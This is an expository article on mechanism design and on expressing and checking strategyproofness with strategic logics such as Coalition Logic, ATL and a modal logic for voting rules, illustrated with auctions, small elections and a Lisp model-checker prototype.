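# Expressing and checking strategyproofness with strategic logics

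## Mechanisms, strategyproofness and model checking

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a procedure, such as an election, an auction or a school admission scheme, so that participants who pursue their own interests still bring about a good result. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares it to designing algorithms and protocols. Its distinctive difficulty is that the designer has to ask participants for private information, such as how a voter ranks the candidates or what a painting is worth to a bidder, and they can lie.

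A rule is strategyproof, roughly, if no one can gain by lying. Since 2003, computer scientists have worked on checking this property automatically. They write the property as a formula in a logic about strategies, describe the rule as a finite graph, and run an algorithm to decide whether the formula holds in the graph. *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent and quite general version of the method.

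### Types, outcomes and mechanisms

Each participant, or *agent*, has a *type*, the private information that determines how much the agent values each possible *outcome*. In an auction of one painting, the outcome is the winner, and a bidder's type can be a single number. In an election, the outcome is the elected candidate, and a voter's type is a ranking of the candidates. A *type profile* lists one type for each agent.

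When a mechanism involves payments, the usual assumption is that each agent tries to maximise its *utility*, which is its valuation of the outcome minus its payment. A bidder who values the painting at 10 and gets it for 7 has utility 3, and a losing bidder who pays nothing has utility 0. This treats money as a common measure of preferences, an assumption Nisan calls fairly reasonable in many circumstances. It leaves out bidders with tight budgets, to whom the last pound they spend matters more than the first.

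A *social choice function* maps each type profile to the outcome the designer wants, for instance "the painting goes to whoever values it most". The designer does not know the types, so cannot apply this function directly and needs a *mechanism*, a set of rules that gives each agent some possible actions and maps the actions taken to an outcome, often with payments. The actions may be marking a ballot, or raising a hand over several rounds of bidding. A *direct-revelation mechanism* has one step, in which each agent's only action is to report a type, truthfully or not. One example is a sealed-bid auction, in which every bidder submits a written value.

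A *strategy* is an agent's full plan of action. A list of strategies, one per agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent would gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. Dominance is a much stronger notion than Nash equilibrium. Rahwan and Larson (2011) point out in *Logical mechanism design* that it requires no assumptions about what the agents know, or even that they believe one another to be rational.

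A direct-revelation mechanism is *strategyproof* if reporting one's true type is a dominant strategy for every agent. (Much of the literature calls the same property truthfulness or incentive compatibility.) To write this down, pick one agent. Let *t* be the agent's true type, *t′* any other type the agent might report, and *r* the list of reports from everyone else. Write f(t, r) for the outcome the mechanism selects when the agent reports *t* and the others report *r*, p(t, r) for what it charges the agent, and v(x, t) for the value of outcome *x* to an agent of type *t*. The mechanism is strategyproof if

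v(f(t, r), t) − p(t, r) ≥ v(f(t′, r), t) − p(t′, r)

for every agent and every choice of *t*, *t′* and *r*. The valuation on both sides uses the true type *t*, because a lie changes what the mechanism does and leaves the agent's wants as they were. The list *r* ranges over everything the others could possibly report, honest or not. And the inequality is weak, so a strategyproof mechanism may well contain lies that cost the liar nothing.

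### The first-price and second-price auctions

In a *first-price sealed-bid auction* the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose Ann values the painting at 10 and Bob at 7, and both bid honestly. Ann wins, pays 10 and has utility 0. Had she bid 8, she would still have won, with utility 2. So the inequality fails and the auction is not strategyproof. How far Ann should lower her bid depends on Bob's bid, which she cannot see. If bids are whole numbers and ties go to Ann, then both bidding 7 is a Nash equilibrium, because Ann would lose the painting by bidding less and overpay by bidding more, and Bob could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to him. But 7 is Ann's best bid only if Bob bids 7, and if he bid 4, her best bid would be 4.

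In a *second-price sealed-bid auction*, designed by the economist William Vickrey, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This auction is strategyproof. The highest bid among Ann's rivals sets a price that she cannot change, and her own bid determines only whether she buys at that price. She wants to buy when the price is below her value and decline when it is above, and an honest bid always does this. Bidding below her value changes the result only when the price lies between her bid and her value, and then she misses a purchase she wanted. Bidding above her value changes the result only when the price lies between her value and her bid, and then she wins at a loss.

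A strategyproof mechanism can have dishonest equilibria, even though honesty is a safe plan for each bidder. Suppose Bob bids 20 and Ann bids 0 in the second-price auction. Bob gets the painting for nothing, Ann could outbid him only by paying 20, and neither gains by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the wrong person wins. Under Nisan's definition, a mechanism implements a social choice function if *some* equilibrium of the right kind produces the wanted outcome, so other equilibria may still produce bad ones.

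The second-price rule is one of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. A VCG mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total of reported valuations and, in its most common form, charges each agent the loss that the agent's presence causes to the others. With one painting, Ann's presence deprives Bob of a painting worth 7 to him, so she pays 7. All VCG mechanisms are strategyproof, and they are the standard test case for automated checks of auctions.

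### What strategyproof rules can achieve

Strategyproofness is much harder to achieve in elections, which usually have no payments. Take a voter who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and knows that *a* has no chance. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, this voter may do better by voting for *b* to keep *c* from winning. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that a wide class of voting rules has this problem. If a deterministic rule accepts every possible ranking from every voter, and at least three candidates can each win under some profile of rankings, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

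Each condition in the theorem is needed. Majority vote between two candidates is strategyproof, and so is a rule that takes ballots on ten candidates but holds a majority vote between a fixed two of them. The theorem therefore requires that at least three candidates can win. If the candidates stand on a line from left to right and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite, electing the median favourite is strategyproof. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategyproof, but the result then depends on chance. Payments can make a mechanism strategyproof too, as in the second-price auction.

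When at least three candidates can win and voters may rank the candidates in any order, every deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship is already known not to be strategyproof, so there is no need to check this by machine. A program can still be useful for finding specific ballots under which a voter gains from lying, or for checking rules when voters' preferences follow some restricted pattern.

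The other classical result, the *revelation principle*, is more encouraging. It states that if any mechanism, with any number of rounds, implements a social choice function in dominant strategies, then some strategyproof direct-revelation mechanism implements it with the same payments. The proof constructs a new mechanism that collects the agents' reported types and runs the old mechanism using the dominant strategies for those types. An agent who lies only changes which strategy is used for them in the old mechanism, and by assumption no other strategy would serve them better than the dominant one for their true type.

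Mechanisms with several rounds deserve study as well as one-step mechanisms. Nisan notes that they can greatly reduce how much the participants have to communicate or compute, and auctioneers use them in practice. In a Dutch auction, for example, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it, and no bidder ever states a full valuation. A method for checking real mechanisms therefore has to handle play that unfolds over time, which model checking was designed to do.

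### Model checking and concurrent game structures

Model checking began as a way to verify hardware and software. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as the problem of deciding whether a given formula holds at a given state of a given model. For a finite model, the output is a yes or a no, or a numerical value in the numerical logics that researchers use for auctions. A model checker accounts for all the ways things could go in the model, whereas a simulation samples only some of them. The guarantee covers only the model that was checked, with that number of agents and that list of possible bids.

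The usual model for interacting agents is a *concurrent game structure*, a graph of positions in which all agents choose actions at once and the joint choice fixes the next position. To specify one, a modeller lists:

- the agents and the positions;
- the actions open to each agent at each position;
- a transition function, which gives the next position for every position and every joint choice there;
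- a labelling, which records the basic facts true at each position.

In a small example, two voters decide on a motion, which passes only if both vote yes. The game has three positions, *open*, *passed* and *rejected*. At *open*, each voter chooses yes or no, which makes four joint choices. The pair (yes, yes) leads to *passed* and the other three pairs lead to *rejected*. At *passed* and *rejected*, the only action is to wait, which leads back to the same position. Every play is therefore an infinite path through the graph, even though nothing happens after the vote.

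Temporal operators describe such paths. The table shows how each of the four commonly used operators evaluates at the start of the play *open, passed, passed, …*, in which both voters said yes.

| Operator | The formula holds on a path if | Example | On this play |
|---|---|---|---|
| next (X) | its argument holds from the second position on the path | next *passed* | true |
| eventually (F) | its argument holds now or at some later point | eventually *passed* | true |
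| always (G) | its argument holds now and at every later point | always *passed* | false, since the first position is *open* |
| until (U) | the right-hand argument holds now or at some later point, and the left-hand one at every point before that | *open* until *passed* | true |

Unlike the everyday word, the logical operator "until" requires its second condition to come true eventually. "*open* until *passed*" is therefore false on a play that ends in rejection, because *passed* never comes true.

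A temporal formula describes one play, whereas a designer wants to know what the voters can bring about. Voter 1 can make the motion fail by voting no, whatever voter 2 does. Neither voter can make it pass alone, but the two can together. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) keeps the temporal operators and adds a way to express what individual agents and groups can bring about.

One can also check strategyproofness by hand in this small game. Suppose each voter either wants the motion or opposes it, and an honest vote matches the voter's opinion. For each voter there are two possible opinions, one possible lie and two possible votes by the other, which makes four comparisons per voter and eight in all. An opponent who votes no always gets the motion rejected, which is the best result for that voter. A supporter who votes yes gets the motion passed if the other voter also votes yes, and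 if the other votes no, the motion fails either way. Lying never helps either voter, so the rule is strategyproof. But these comparisons depend on the voters' preferences, which the graph does not contain. A model checker can make the same comparisons only if the model or the formula includes the preferences, and much of the work on strategic logics for mechanisms concerns how to include them.

Research is still active and now covers mechanisms much more unusual than a two-person vote. In *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions*, Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel (2025) study auctions in which competing sellers pay buyers to invite their friends, so the set of bidders changes during play. Their model-checking procedures can test, among other things, whether a set of sellers' choices is a Nash equilibrium.

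### Why automate the check

Eight comparisons can be checked by hand, but with five voters who each rank four candidates there are 24 possible ballots per voter, close to eight million profiles, and over 900 million combinations of a profile, a voter and a lie. Instead of going through these one at a time, a mathematician looks for an argument that covers them all at once, as with the price tag in the second-price auction. Such arguments are hard to find for complicated mechanisms. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*, by Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, justifies automation on the grounds that verification by hand can be very difficult and time-consuming.

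Hand proofs can also contain errors. The newest evidence comes from *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), for which Garg had language models translate papers on economics and computation into Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. In the 20 fully translated papers, 14 of them Garg's own, Garg found no fatal mistakes, but did find minor errors that could be patched, unstated assumptions, and true theorems with incorrect proofs. The papers cover ratings, matching and admissions as well as auctions, so this is evidence about hand proofs in the wider field rather than proofs of strategyproofness in particular. It suggests that published theorems are mostly true, but that their proofs deserve somewhat less confidence. Even a correct proof does not prevent a programmer from implementing the mechanism wrongly, a risk that Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided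 Verification in Mechanism Design*, expect to grow as mechanisms become more complex.

Barthe and colleagues also point out that strategyproofness is effective only if participants believe in it, a problem that better proofs on paper would not solve. In Denver and New Orleans, officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference, which was the best strategy under the matching system in use. Interviewers found that many parents had heard this advice but few trusted it. They followed their own strategies instead, based on mistaken ideas of how the match worked. In a strategyproof system that assigns Israeli psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants misreported their preferences in obvious ways, and others may have done so more subtly.

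Barthe and colleagues' remedy is a formal proof that serves as a certificate. The designer, who understands the mechanism, does the hard work of constructing the proof, and any participant can then check it by running a program, without having to follow the reasoning. It is unclear whether this would have convinced the parents in Denver, who had not believed a true statement from people in a position to know. With a certificate, participants have to trust the checking program and whoever formalized the claim that lying never helps, rather than the school district. The program cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, and Garg reports that formalization errors are most common at this step.

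## Logics of what groups of agents can bring about

Coalition Logic and ATL are languages for describing what agents can bring about. In the two-voter example, they can express that voter 1 can make the motion fail. They are good at describing how a mechanism distributes power among its participants but much worse at describing incentives, which strategyproofness is about.

### Coalition Logic

*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) introduces Pauly's logic, which has one new operator. The formula ⟨C⟩φ means that the agents in the set C, called a *coalition*, can guarantee that φ holds at the next position, whatever the other agents do. A coalition may contain any number of agents, from none to all, and its members need not have agreed to anything.

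Models of Coalition Logic represent power directly, using an *effectivity function* that lists, for each coalition and position, the sets of positions into which the coalition can force the next step of the game. In *Logics for Coalitional Games*, Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues define ⟨C⟩φ as true at a position if C's list there contains a set in which φ is true at every member. In the two-voter game, voter 1's list at *open* contains {*rejected*}, which a no vote forces, and {*passed*, *rejected*}, which is all that a yes vote can ensure. Both sets contain *rejected*, so ⟨1⟩*passed* is false at *open*. The list for both voters together also contains {*passed*}, so ⟨1, 2⟩*passed* is true there.

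### Alternating-time Temporal Logic

Coalition Logic describes only what a coalition can bring about in one step, which is not enough for an auction with many rounds. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents ATL, which combines coalitions with the four temporal operators from the previous section. In an ATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, φ starts with one of these operators. For example, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ eventually *passed* means that voters 1 and 2 can together make sure the motion eventually passes. Coalition Logic's ⟨C⟩φ is written ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ in ATL.

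According to Laroussinie's survey of temporal logics for games, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ holds at a position if the members of C can choose strategies, one each, such that φ holds on every play that starts there and in which they follow those strategies. C must choose its strategies first, and they must work against everything the other agents might do. Alur and colleagues describe this as a game between a protagonist who makes C's choices and an antagonist who makes all the others.

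Ordinary temporal logic cannot express what a group of agents can bring about. Computation Tree Logic (CTL), a standard language for checking hardware and software, lets a formula state that something happens on every play or on at least one. The two-voter rule and a rule under which voter 1 decides alone give games with the same three positions and the same arrows, since *open* can lead to *passed* or to *rejected* in either case. The truth of a CTL formula depends only on the positions, their labels and the arrows, so every CTL formula has the same truth value in both games. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ next *passed* is false when both votes are needed and true when voter 1 decides alone. ATL includes CTL's two quantifiers as extreme cases. "On some play" is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ with every agent in C, and "on every play" is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ with C empty.

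The difference also matters in engineering. Alur and colleagues cite a multiprocessor computer whose verifiers wanted to show that no processor could be locked out of a memory cell forever. The verifiers' CTL formula means only that a given processor *a* can always get access eventually if all the processors cooperate. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ replaces "on some play", the formula means that *a* can get access no matter what the others do.

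In games with simultaneous moves, a coalition may be unable to guarantee an outcome even though the other agents cannot prevent it. Laroussinie points out that in rock-paper-scissors, neither player has a strategy that guarantees a win or one that prevents the other from winning.

### A specification for choosing between two outcomes

Marc Pauly saw that one could use such formulas to write down what a voting procedure should do. Wooldridge, Ågotnes and colleagues (2007), in *Logic for Automated Mechanism Design*, work through an example from Pauly's doctoral thesis. Two individuals, A and B, have to choose between outcomes *p* and *q*. Together they should be able to get either one, they should not be able to get both at once, and neither should be able to dictate the result. In ATL this becomes seven requirements:

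1. ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ next *p*
2. ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ next *q*
3. not ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ next (*p* and *q*)
4. not ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next *p*
5. not ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ next *p*
6. not ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next *q*
7. not ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ next *q*

In the candidate mechanism, A and B each vote for *p* or *q*. If they agree, the mechanism selects that outcome, and if they disagree, it selects one of the two nondeterministically. The model allows either result and attaches no probability to them.

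To check the mechanism, Wooldridge and colleagues encoded it for MOCHA, a model checker for ATL. The program has three modules. AgentA and AgentB each control one true-or-false variable, their vote, which is false for *p* and true for *q*. The third module, Environment, waits for both votes and then sets the variable *outcome*. If the votes match, it copies them. If they differ, it can use either of two commands, one that sets *outcome* to true and one that sets it to false. Environment therefore counts as a third agent. It belongs to no coalition in the seven formulas, so A and B cannot rely on its choice.

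MOCHA confirmed all seven requirements, and one can see why by hand. A and B can get *p* by both voting for it, and likewise *q*, but never *p* and *q* together, because a single variable cannot have two values. If A alone tries for *p*, B can vote for *q* and Environment can then break the tie in favour of *q*. A fixed tie-break would not work, because if ties always went to *p*, A could force *p* just by voting for it, and requirements 4 and 5 would fail.

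Writing the code also required deciding whether agents could see each other's votes, which the informal description had left open. In the MOCHA program, each agent can in principle see the other's vote, although neither uses it. Wooldridge and colleagues could equally have hidden the votes from everyone but Environment, and they expect more realistic applications to need this.

The seven formulas also hold in some odd mechanisms, including two variants that are not in the paper but are easy to check. In the first, a disagreement leads to neither *p* nor *q*. To exclude this mechanism, the designer would have to add the requirement that *p* or *q* comes about on every play. In the second, two votes for *p* elect *q*, two votes for *q* elect *p*, and ties work as before. A and B have the same powers as in the original, with the names of the ballots swapped, so the formulas still hold, but a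 voter who wants *p* should now always vote for *q*. The specification does not include what the voters want or which ballot would be honest, so a rule can satisfy it whether it rewards or punishes honesty.

### The 2003 programme and its gaps

Pauly and Wooldridge set out the general approach in their 2003 workshop paper *Logic for Mechanism Design – A Manifesto*. The approach covers designing mechanisms as well as checking them, since designing one amounts to finding a model that satisfies the formula for the requirements. They tried it on two voting procedures and recommended auctions as the next test, because auctions are complex enough for verification to be useful but simple enough for it to be feasible.

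They acknowledged, in a passage that Maubert and colleagues quote, that preferences, strategies and equilibria are all "inadequately represented" in both the models and the languages. They also left open whether the field would ever settle on one general-purpose logic. The gaps in representing preferences and strategies are serious for strategyproofness, which is a claim about both preferences (the agent must not do better by lying) and strategies (telling the truth is compared with particular lies). In ATL, the truth condition of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ refers to strategies, but the language has no names for them. One can write that Ann has some strategy that works, but not that one particular strategy works at least as well as another.

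### Adding knowledge, preferences and quantifiers

Much of the later work extends ATL. Wooldridge and colleagues did a good deal of it and surveyed it in a 2007 paper.

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders must not know each other's bids, and ATL cannot express this requirement. One extension of ATL adds an operator K for each agent, so that K<sub>a</sub>φ means that agent *a* knows φ. A designer can then require that *a* and *b* be able to share a piece of information while a third agent *c* does not learn it. Combining knowledge with ability requires care. Suppose Bob has already sealed his bid and Ann may bid any amount she likes. Some bid of Ann's would beat Bob's, so ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩ eventually *Ann wins* is true, even though Ann does not know which bid that is. To avoid this, a logic has to restrict agents to strategies that depend only on what they can observe.

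Preferences proved harder to express. One can write them in plain ATL by adding a basic fact for every agent and every number, such as "agent *i* has utility 3 here", but Wooldridge and colleagues find this unattractive. One alternative they report is an operator [C : φ]ψ, which means that if the agents in C prefer φ and act accordingly, then ψ follows. It assumes that C's preferences are public, which comes close to removing the problem mechanism design is meant to solve, since agents may conceal their preferences or lie about them. Another of their logics has formulas stating that an agent prefers one outcome to another, and this was enough to describe when groups have a reason to break away from an agreement. A third can express Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, as a single axiom, though they concede that its formulas are not natural for humans to read. In 2007 they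 concluded that there was not yet an entirely satisfactory way to put preferences into an ATL-like logic.

The third addition concerns the length of formulas. Suppose *n* voters choose between outcomes ω₁ and ω₂, and the designer wants every majority to be able to select either outcome and no smaller group to be able to select any. In ATL the designer has to mention the coalitions one by one. With three voters there are four majorities, but with 21 voters there are more than a million. In Quantified Coalition Logic, a formula can refer to coalitions by a property P instead. ⟨P⟩φ means that some coalition with property P can achieve φ, and [P]φ means that every coalition with property P can. If maj(*n*) is the property of containing more than half of the *n* voters, the specification becomes

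- [maj(*n*)]ω₁ and [maj(*n*)]ω₂, so that every majority can select either outcome;
- not ⟨not maj(*n*)⟩ω₁ and not ⟨not maj(*n*)⟩ω₂, so that no other coalition can select one.

These formulas hardly grow with the number of voters, and model checking is no harder than for the corresponding part of ATL.

Other procedures distribute power in the same way as majority voting. Nieland (2002), in *Coalition Logic for Voting Procedures*, describes a puzzle in which a father who wants to remarry asks his three daughters, all living abroad, to choose between two candidates. Any two daughters must be able to get the candidate they want, and he wants to keep his phone bill low. Calling the daughters in turn until two agree can take three calls. Two calls always suffice if he asks the first daughter which of her sisters should decide, and then calls that sister. Any two daughters can still get either candidate.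 If the first daughter is one of the two, she names the other, who picks the candidate they want. If she is not, whichever of the two is called picks that candidate. Nieland notes that the daughters may have to phone each other first, so they may pay part of what the father saves. In a majority vote between two candidates, each daughter can simply vote for her favourite, but in the two-call procedure the first daughter states no preference between the candidates, and her best answer depends on what her sisters want.

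### First-order ATL and the English auction

In *Abstraction-based Verification of Infinite-state Reactive Modules*, Belardinelli and Lomuscio extend ATL to handle numbers, such as the bids in an auction. Their first-order ATL has variables for values such as prices and the quantifiers "for all *x*" and "there is an *x*", so a formula can compare a bid now with a bid later. They apply it to an English auction, in which bidders openly outbid one another until nobody goes higher. Each bidder in the model has a public bid and a private true value, and both can be any rational number.

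One of their formulas means that at every point, a bidder whose current bid is *x* either has reached their true value or has a strategy for eventually bidding more than *x*. Another expresses a simple form of collusion: ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ eventually *some member of C wins*. Their formula for manipulation means that if a bidder has a strategy to win with a bid of *x*, the others cannot stop this bidder from winning with *x* below the bidder's true value.

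With rational bids, the model has infinitely many positions, which a model checker normally couldn't handle. But the bidding rules and the formulas only involve whether one number is equal to or smaller than another. Belardinelli and Lomuscio prove that a large enough finite set of stand-ins can therefore replace the rational numbers without changing the answers.

The manipulation formula is still quite far from expressing strategyproofness. An honest bidder in an English auction also hopes to win for less than their true value, so such a win is weak evidence that the auction rewards dishonesty. The language cannot express utility, which is a value minus a payment, because it can compare numbers but not subtract them. The model also forbids bids above a bidder's true value, whereas a proof of strategyproofness has to show that such bids do not benefit the bidder. Maubert and colleagues object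 more generally that first-order ATL cannot express dominance.

### Why guarantees are not enough

Dominance requires comparing two reports by one agent while everyone else's reports stay the same. ATL's operator evaluates a strategy against everything the others could do, and nesting a second operator inside the first does not help. In ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ eventually *p*, as Laroussinie explains, the inner operator releases A from the strategy fixed by the outer one, so B's strategy has to work whatever A then does. One therefore cannot fix Bob's bid with one operator and use another to try out Ann's bids against it.

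Laroussinie illustrates the difficulty with a server that handles requests from several agents. The designer wants one server strategy under which each agent can get its request granted. If the inner operator is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩, the agent must succeed even against an uncooperative server. If it is ⟨⟨server, agent⟩⟩, the server may use a different strategy for each agent. Laroussinie solves this with a version of ATL in which strategies already chosen stay in force when inner operators are evaluated.

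The two auctions from the previous section illustrate what goes wrong for strategyproofness, though this comparison is not a published result. Ann again values the painting at 10, Bob may bid any whole number from 0 to 20, and ties go to Ann. For each of three bids by Ann, the table gives her guaranteed (worst-case) utility and her utility if Bob bids 7.

| Ann's bid | First-price: guaranteed | First-price: if Bob bids 7 | Second-price: guaranteed | Second-price: if Bob bids 7 |
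|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3 |

The two "guaranteed" columns are identical. In either auction, Bob can outbid an honest or low bid and leave Ann with nothing, and an exaggerated bid exposes her to a loss. An honest bid guarantees her a utility of 0, and no other bid guarantees more. So ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩ eventually *Ann's utility is at least 0* is true in both auctions, and the same formula with 1 in place of 0 is false in both. These formulas don't distinguish the two auctions, even though only the second-price auction is strategyproof, because they depend only on Ann's worst case and so miss what she can gain by shading her bid in the first-price auction.

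ATL can still express strategyproofness if the auction is finite and its final positions record all the bids and utilities, because every comparison can then be written as a separate clause. One such clause is that if bids of 10 and 7 give Ann a utility of 0, then bids of 8 and 7 do not give her more than 0. Even CTL is enough for this. But for the election with five voters and four candidates from the previous section, the formula would have over 900 million clauses, and writing it would require the designer to do most of the checking first.

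Adding payoffs to ATL does not remove the difficulty. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) attaches numerical thresholds to the coalition operator, so that a formula can require one joint strategy both to achieve a goal and to secure a certain long-run average payoff. In one example, however often other traffic blocks the aisle, two warehouse robots can keep serving both of their loading bays forever and guarantee each bay an average score of 1/3, the highest common score possible.

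Najib then asks whether the logic can express that a list of strategies is in the *core*, meaning that no coalition can switch strategies and make all its members strictly better off whatever the other agents do. When each agent cares only about whether a single goal comes true, ATL* (a version of ATL with freer use of the temporal operators) can at least express that such a list exists. An agent who has missed the goal is better off if and only if the goal comes true, whatever strategies everyone was using before. With numerical payoffs, an agent is better off only if it gets more than it was getting before, and that amount depends on the strategies under consideration. Najib's thresholds are fixed numbers, so the usual formula no longer works, though Najib notes that another formula might.

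The same obstacle applies to strategyproofness. Ann gains from lying only if she earns more than honesty would have earned her against the same bids from the others, and this threshold varies with those bids. According to Najib, a direct formula for the core would need names for strategies, a way to assign them to agents, and terms for the resulting payoffs. Strategy Logic provides the first two, and its quantitative version SL[F] adds numbers.

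## A modal logic for voting rules in which everyone votes once

If every voter submits one ballot and a fixed rule then selects the winner, expressing strategyproofness does not require the full power of Strategy Logic. A logic only has to compare an honest ballot with a false one while the other ballots stay the same, which ATL's coalition operator cannot do directly. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2011) defines a logic whose coalition operator changes the coalition's ballots and leaves all the others unchanged.

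### The language and its truth conditions

The logic assumes fixed sets of voters and candidates. Each voter submits a ballot that strictly ranks all the candidates, and the voting rule maps every profile of ballots to one winner. A model consists of the rule and one true ranking for each voter. Its *states* are the profiles of ballots that the voters could submit. With three voters and three candidates, each voter has six possible ballots, so a model has 6³ = 216 states.

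Besides "not", "and" and "or", the language has two kinds of basic fact and two operators.

| Formula | It is true at a state if |
|---|---|
| p<sub>i</sub>(x, y) | voter *i*'s ballot ranks *x* at least as high as *y* |
| x | the rule elects *x* |
| ◇<sub>C</sub>φ | φ is true at some state that differs from this one at most in the ballots of C |
| ◆<sub>i</sub>φ | φ is true at some state whose winner voter *i* truly likes at least as much as the winner here |

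Each diamond has a matching box, □<sub>C</sub>φ, which means that φ is true at the present state and at every state the members of C can reach by changing their ballots. If N is the set of all voters, □<sub>N</sub>φ means that φ is true at every state in the model.

The basic facts p<sub>i</sub>(x, y) describe ballots, whereas ◆<sub>i</sub> depends on true rankings. An example from Troquard and colleagues shows why a logic has to represent the two separately. Two voters choose among *x*, *y* and *z* for a post that *x* now holds, and *x* stays unless both voters rank the same other candidate first. Voter 1's true ranking is *y, x, z* and voter 2's is *z, y, x*. If both are honest, *x* stays. If voter 2 submits *y, z, x* instead, *y* wins, and voter 2 truly prefers *y* to *x*. If the logic had only one ranking per voter, changing voter 2's ballot would also change voter 2's preferences, and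 no formula could express that the lie benefits voter 2 according to their original ranking.

### From best response to strategyproofness

Troquard and colleagues build the formula for strategyproofness in stages. The first is a formula for voter *i*'s ballot being a best response to the other ballots:

BR<sub>i</sub> = for some candidate *x*, (x and □<sub>i</sub>◆<sub>i</sub>x)

Exactly one candidate *x* wins at the current state. The box runs through every ballot that voter *i* could submit instead, and after each change ◆<sub>i</sub>x is true if *i* likes *x* at least as much as the new winner. BR<sub>i</sub> therefore means that no other ballot would get voter *i* a better winner. If it is true for every voter, the state is a Nash equilibrium:

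NE = BR<sub>1</sub> and BR<sub>2</sub> and … and BR<sub>n</sub>

For dominance, each ballot must remain a best response however the other voters change theirs. Writing N∖i for everyone except *i*, the formula is

DOM = for every voter *i*, □<sub>N∖i</sub>BR<sub>i</sub>

These formulas do not yet involve honesty. For that, Troquard and colleagues define two abbreviations for each profile of rankings R. The formula ballot(R) means that the voters have submitted R, and true(R) means that R is what they truly think. Strategyproofness is then

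STRPROOF = for every profile R, true(R) → (ballot(R) → DOM)

The arrow means "if … then". "For every profile" stands for a long conjunction, with 216 clauses for three voters and three candidates. At any state, nearly all of them are true by default, because the voters' submitted or true preferences differ from R.

Since a model contains only one true profile, checking a rule means checking it in many models. Troquard and colleagues show that a formula can describe any rule completely. For majority vote among three voters, the formula is "*a* wins if and only if at least two voters rank *a* above *b*". A rule is strategyproof if and only if its formula implies STRPROOF at every state of every model. There are finitely many models for given voters and candidates, so a program can in principle always decide whether a rule is strategyproof.

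As printed, the formula gives the wrong answer for some rules. It expresses true(R) by comparing neighbouring candidates in R, and Troquard and colleagues note that any comparison involving a candidate who can never win is automatically true, but they do not discuss what this implies for strategyproofness. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b* and *c*, but the rule only holds a majority vote between *a* and *b*. This rule is strategyproof. For a voter who truly prefers *b* to *a*, however, the formula accepts *a, c, b* as a true ranking, because "*a* over *c*" and "*c* over *b*" both involve *c*, who cannot win. It then requires this dishonest ballot to be dominant, so it wrongly rejects the rule. Comparing every pair of candidates, not just neighbours, removes the error. It also permits a much shorter formula: if every ballot orders each pair of possible winners as the voter truly does, then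 DOM.

### A false ranking under plurality

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Biprofile Deviation Logic*, give an example small enough to evaluate by hand. Three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c* by plurality, and ties go to the alphabetically first of the tied candidates. The true rankings are:

- voter 1: *b, a, c*
- voter 2: *a, b, c*
- voter 3: *c, b, a*

If all three voters are honest, each candidate gets one first place and *a* wins on the tie-break, which is the worst result for voter 3. If voter 3 submits *b, a, c* instead, *b* gets two first places and wins, which is better for voter 3. The formulas in the table are evaluated at the honest profile.

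| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BR<sub>1</sub> | true | A vote for *a* changes nothing, and a vote for *c* elects voter 1's last choice |
| BR<sub>2</sub> | true | Voter 2's favourite is already winning |
| BR<sub>3</sub> | false | A vote for *b* elects *b*, whom voter 3 prefers to *a* |
| NE | false | It requires BR<sub>3</sub> |
| DOM | false | It requires BR<sub>3</sub> for all ballots by the others, including these |
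| STRPROOF | false | The ballots match the true rankings, but DOM is false |

The failure comes from □<sub>3</sub>◆<sub>3</sub>a inside BR<sub>3</sub>. Voter 3 can reach the state in which *b* wins, and ◆<sub>3</sub>a is false there because voter 3 prefers *b* to *a*. Only this voter's part of DOM fails. Voters 1 and 2 have dominant honest ballots in this election because the tie-break favours *a*, which one of them ranks first and the other second.

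### The Lisp prototype

Troquard's *Logics of social choice and perspectives on their software implementation* describes a prototype model checker written in Lisp. The program follows the truth conditions literally. To evaluate ◇<sub>C</sub>φ, it tries each combination of ballots for C until it finds one that makes φ true. To evaluate ◆<sub>i</sub>φ, it goes through the profiles whose winner voter *i* likes at least as much as the current winner. This needs little memory but can take a long time, as expected for a PSPACE-complete problem.

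A full table of winners would be very long even for a small election, so the user describes the rule as a list of points. With three candidates, plurality is (1, 0, 0), because only a first place earns a point. The Borda rule is (2, 1, 0), because a first place earns two points and a second place earns one.

Troquard's first run checks plurality with three voters and two candidates. For one set of true preferences, the program searches all the profiles and finds that the honest one is the only dominance equilibrium, meaning the only state where DOM is true. It then confirms that the rule is strategyproof, as expected from theory for a majority vote between two candidates.

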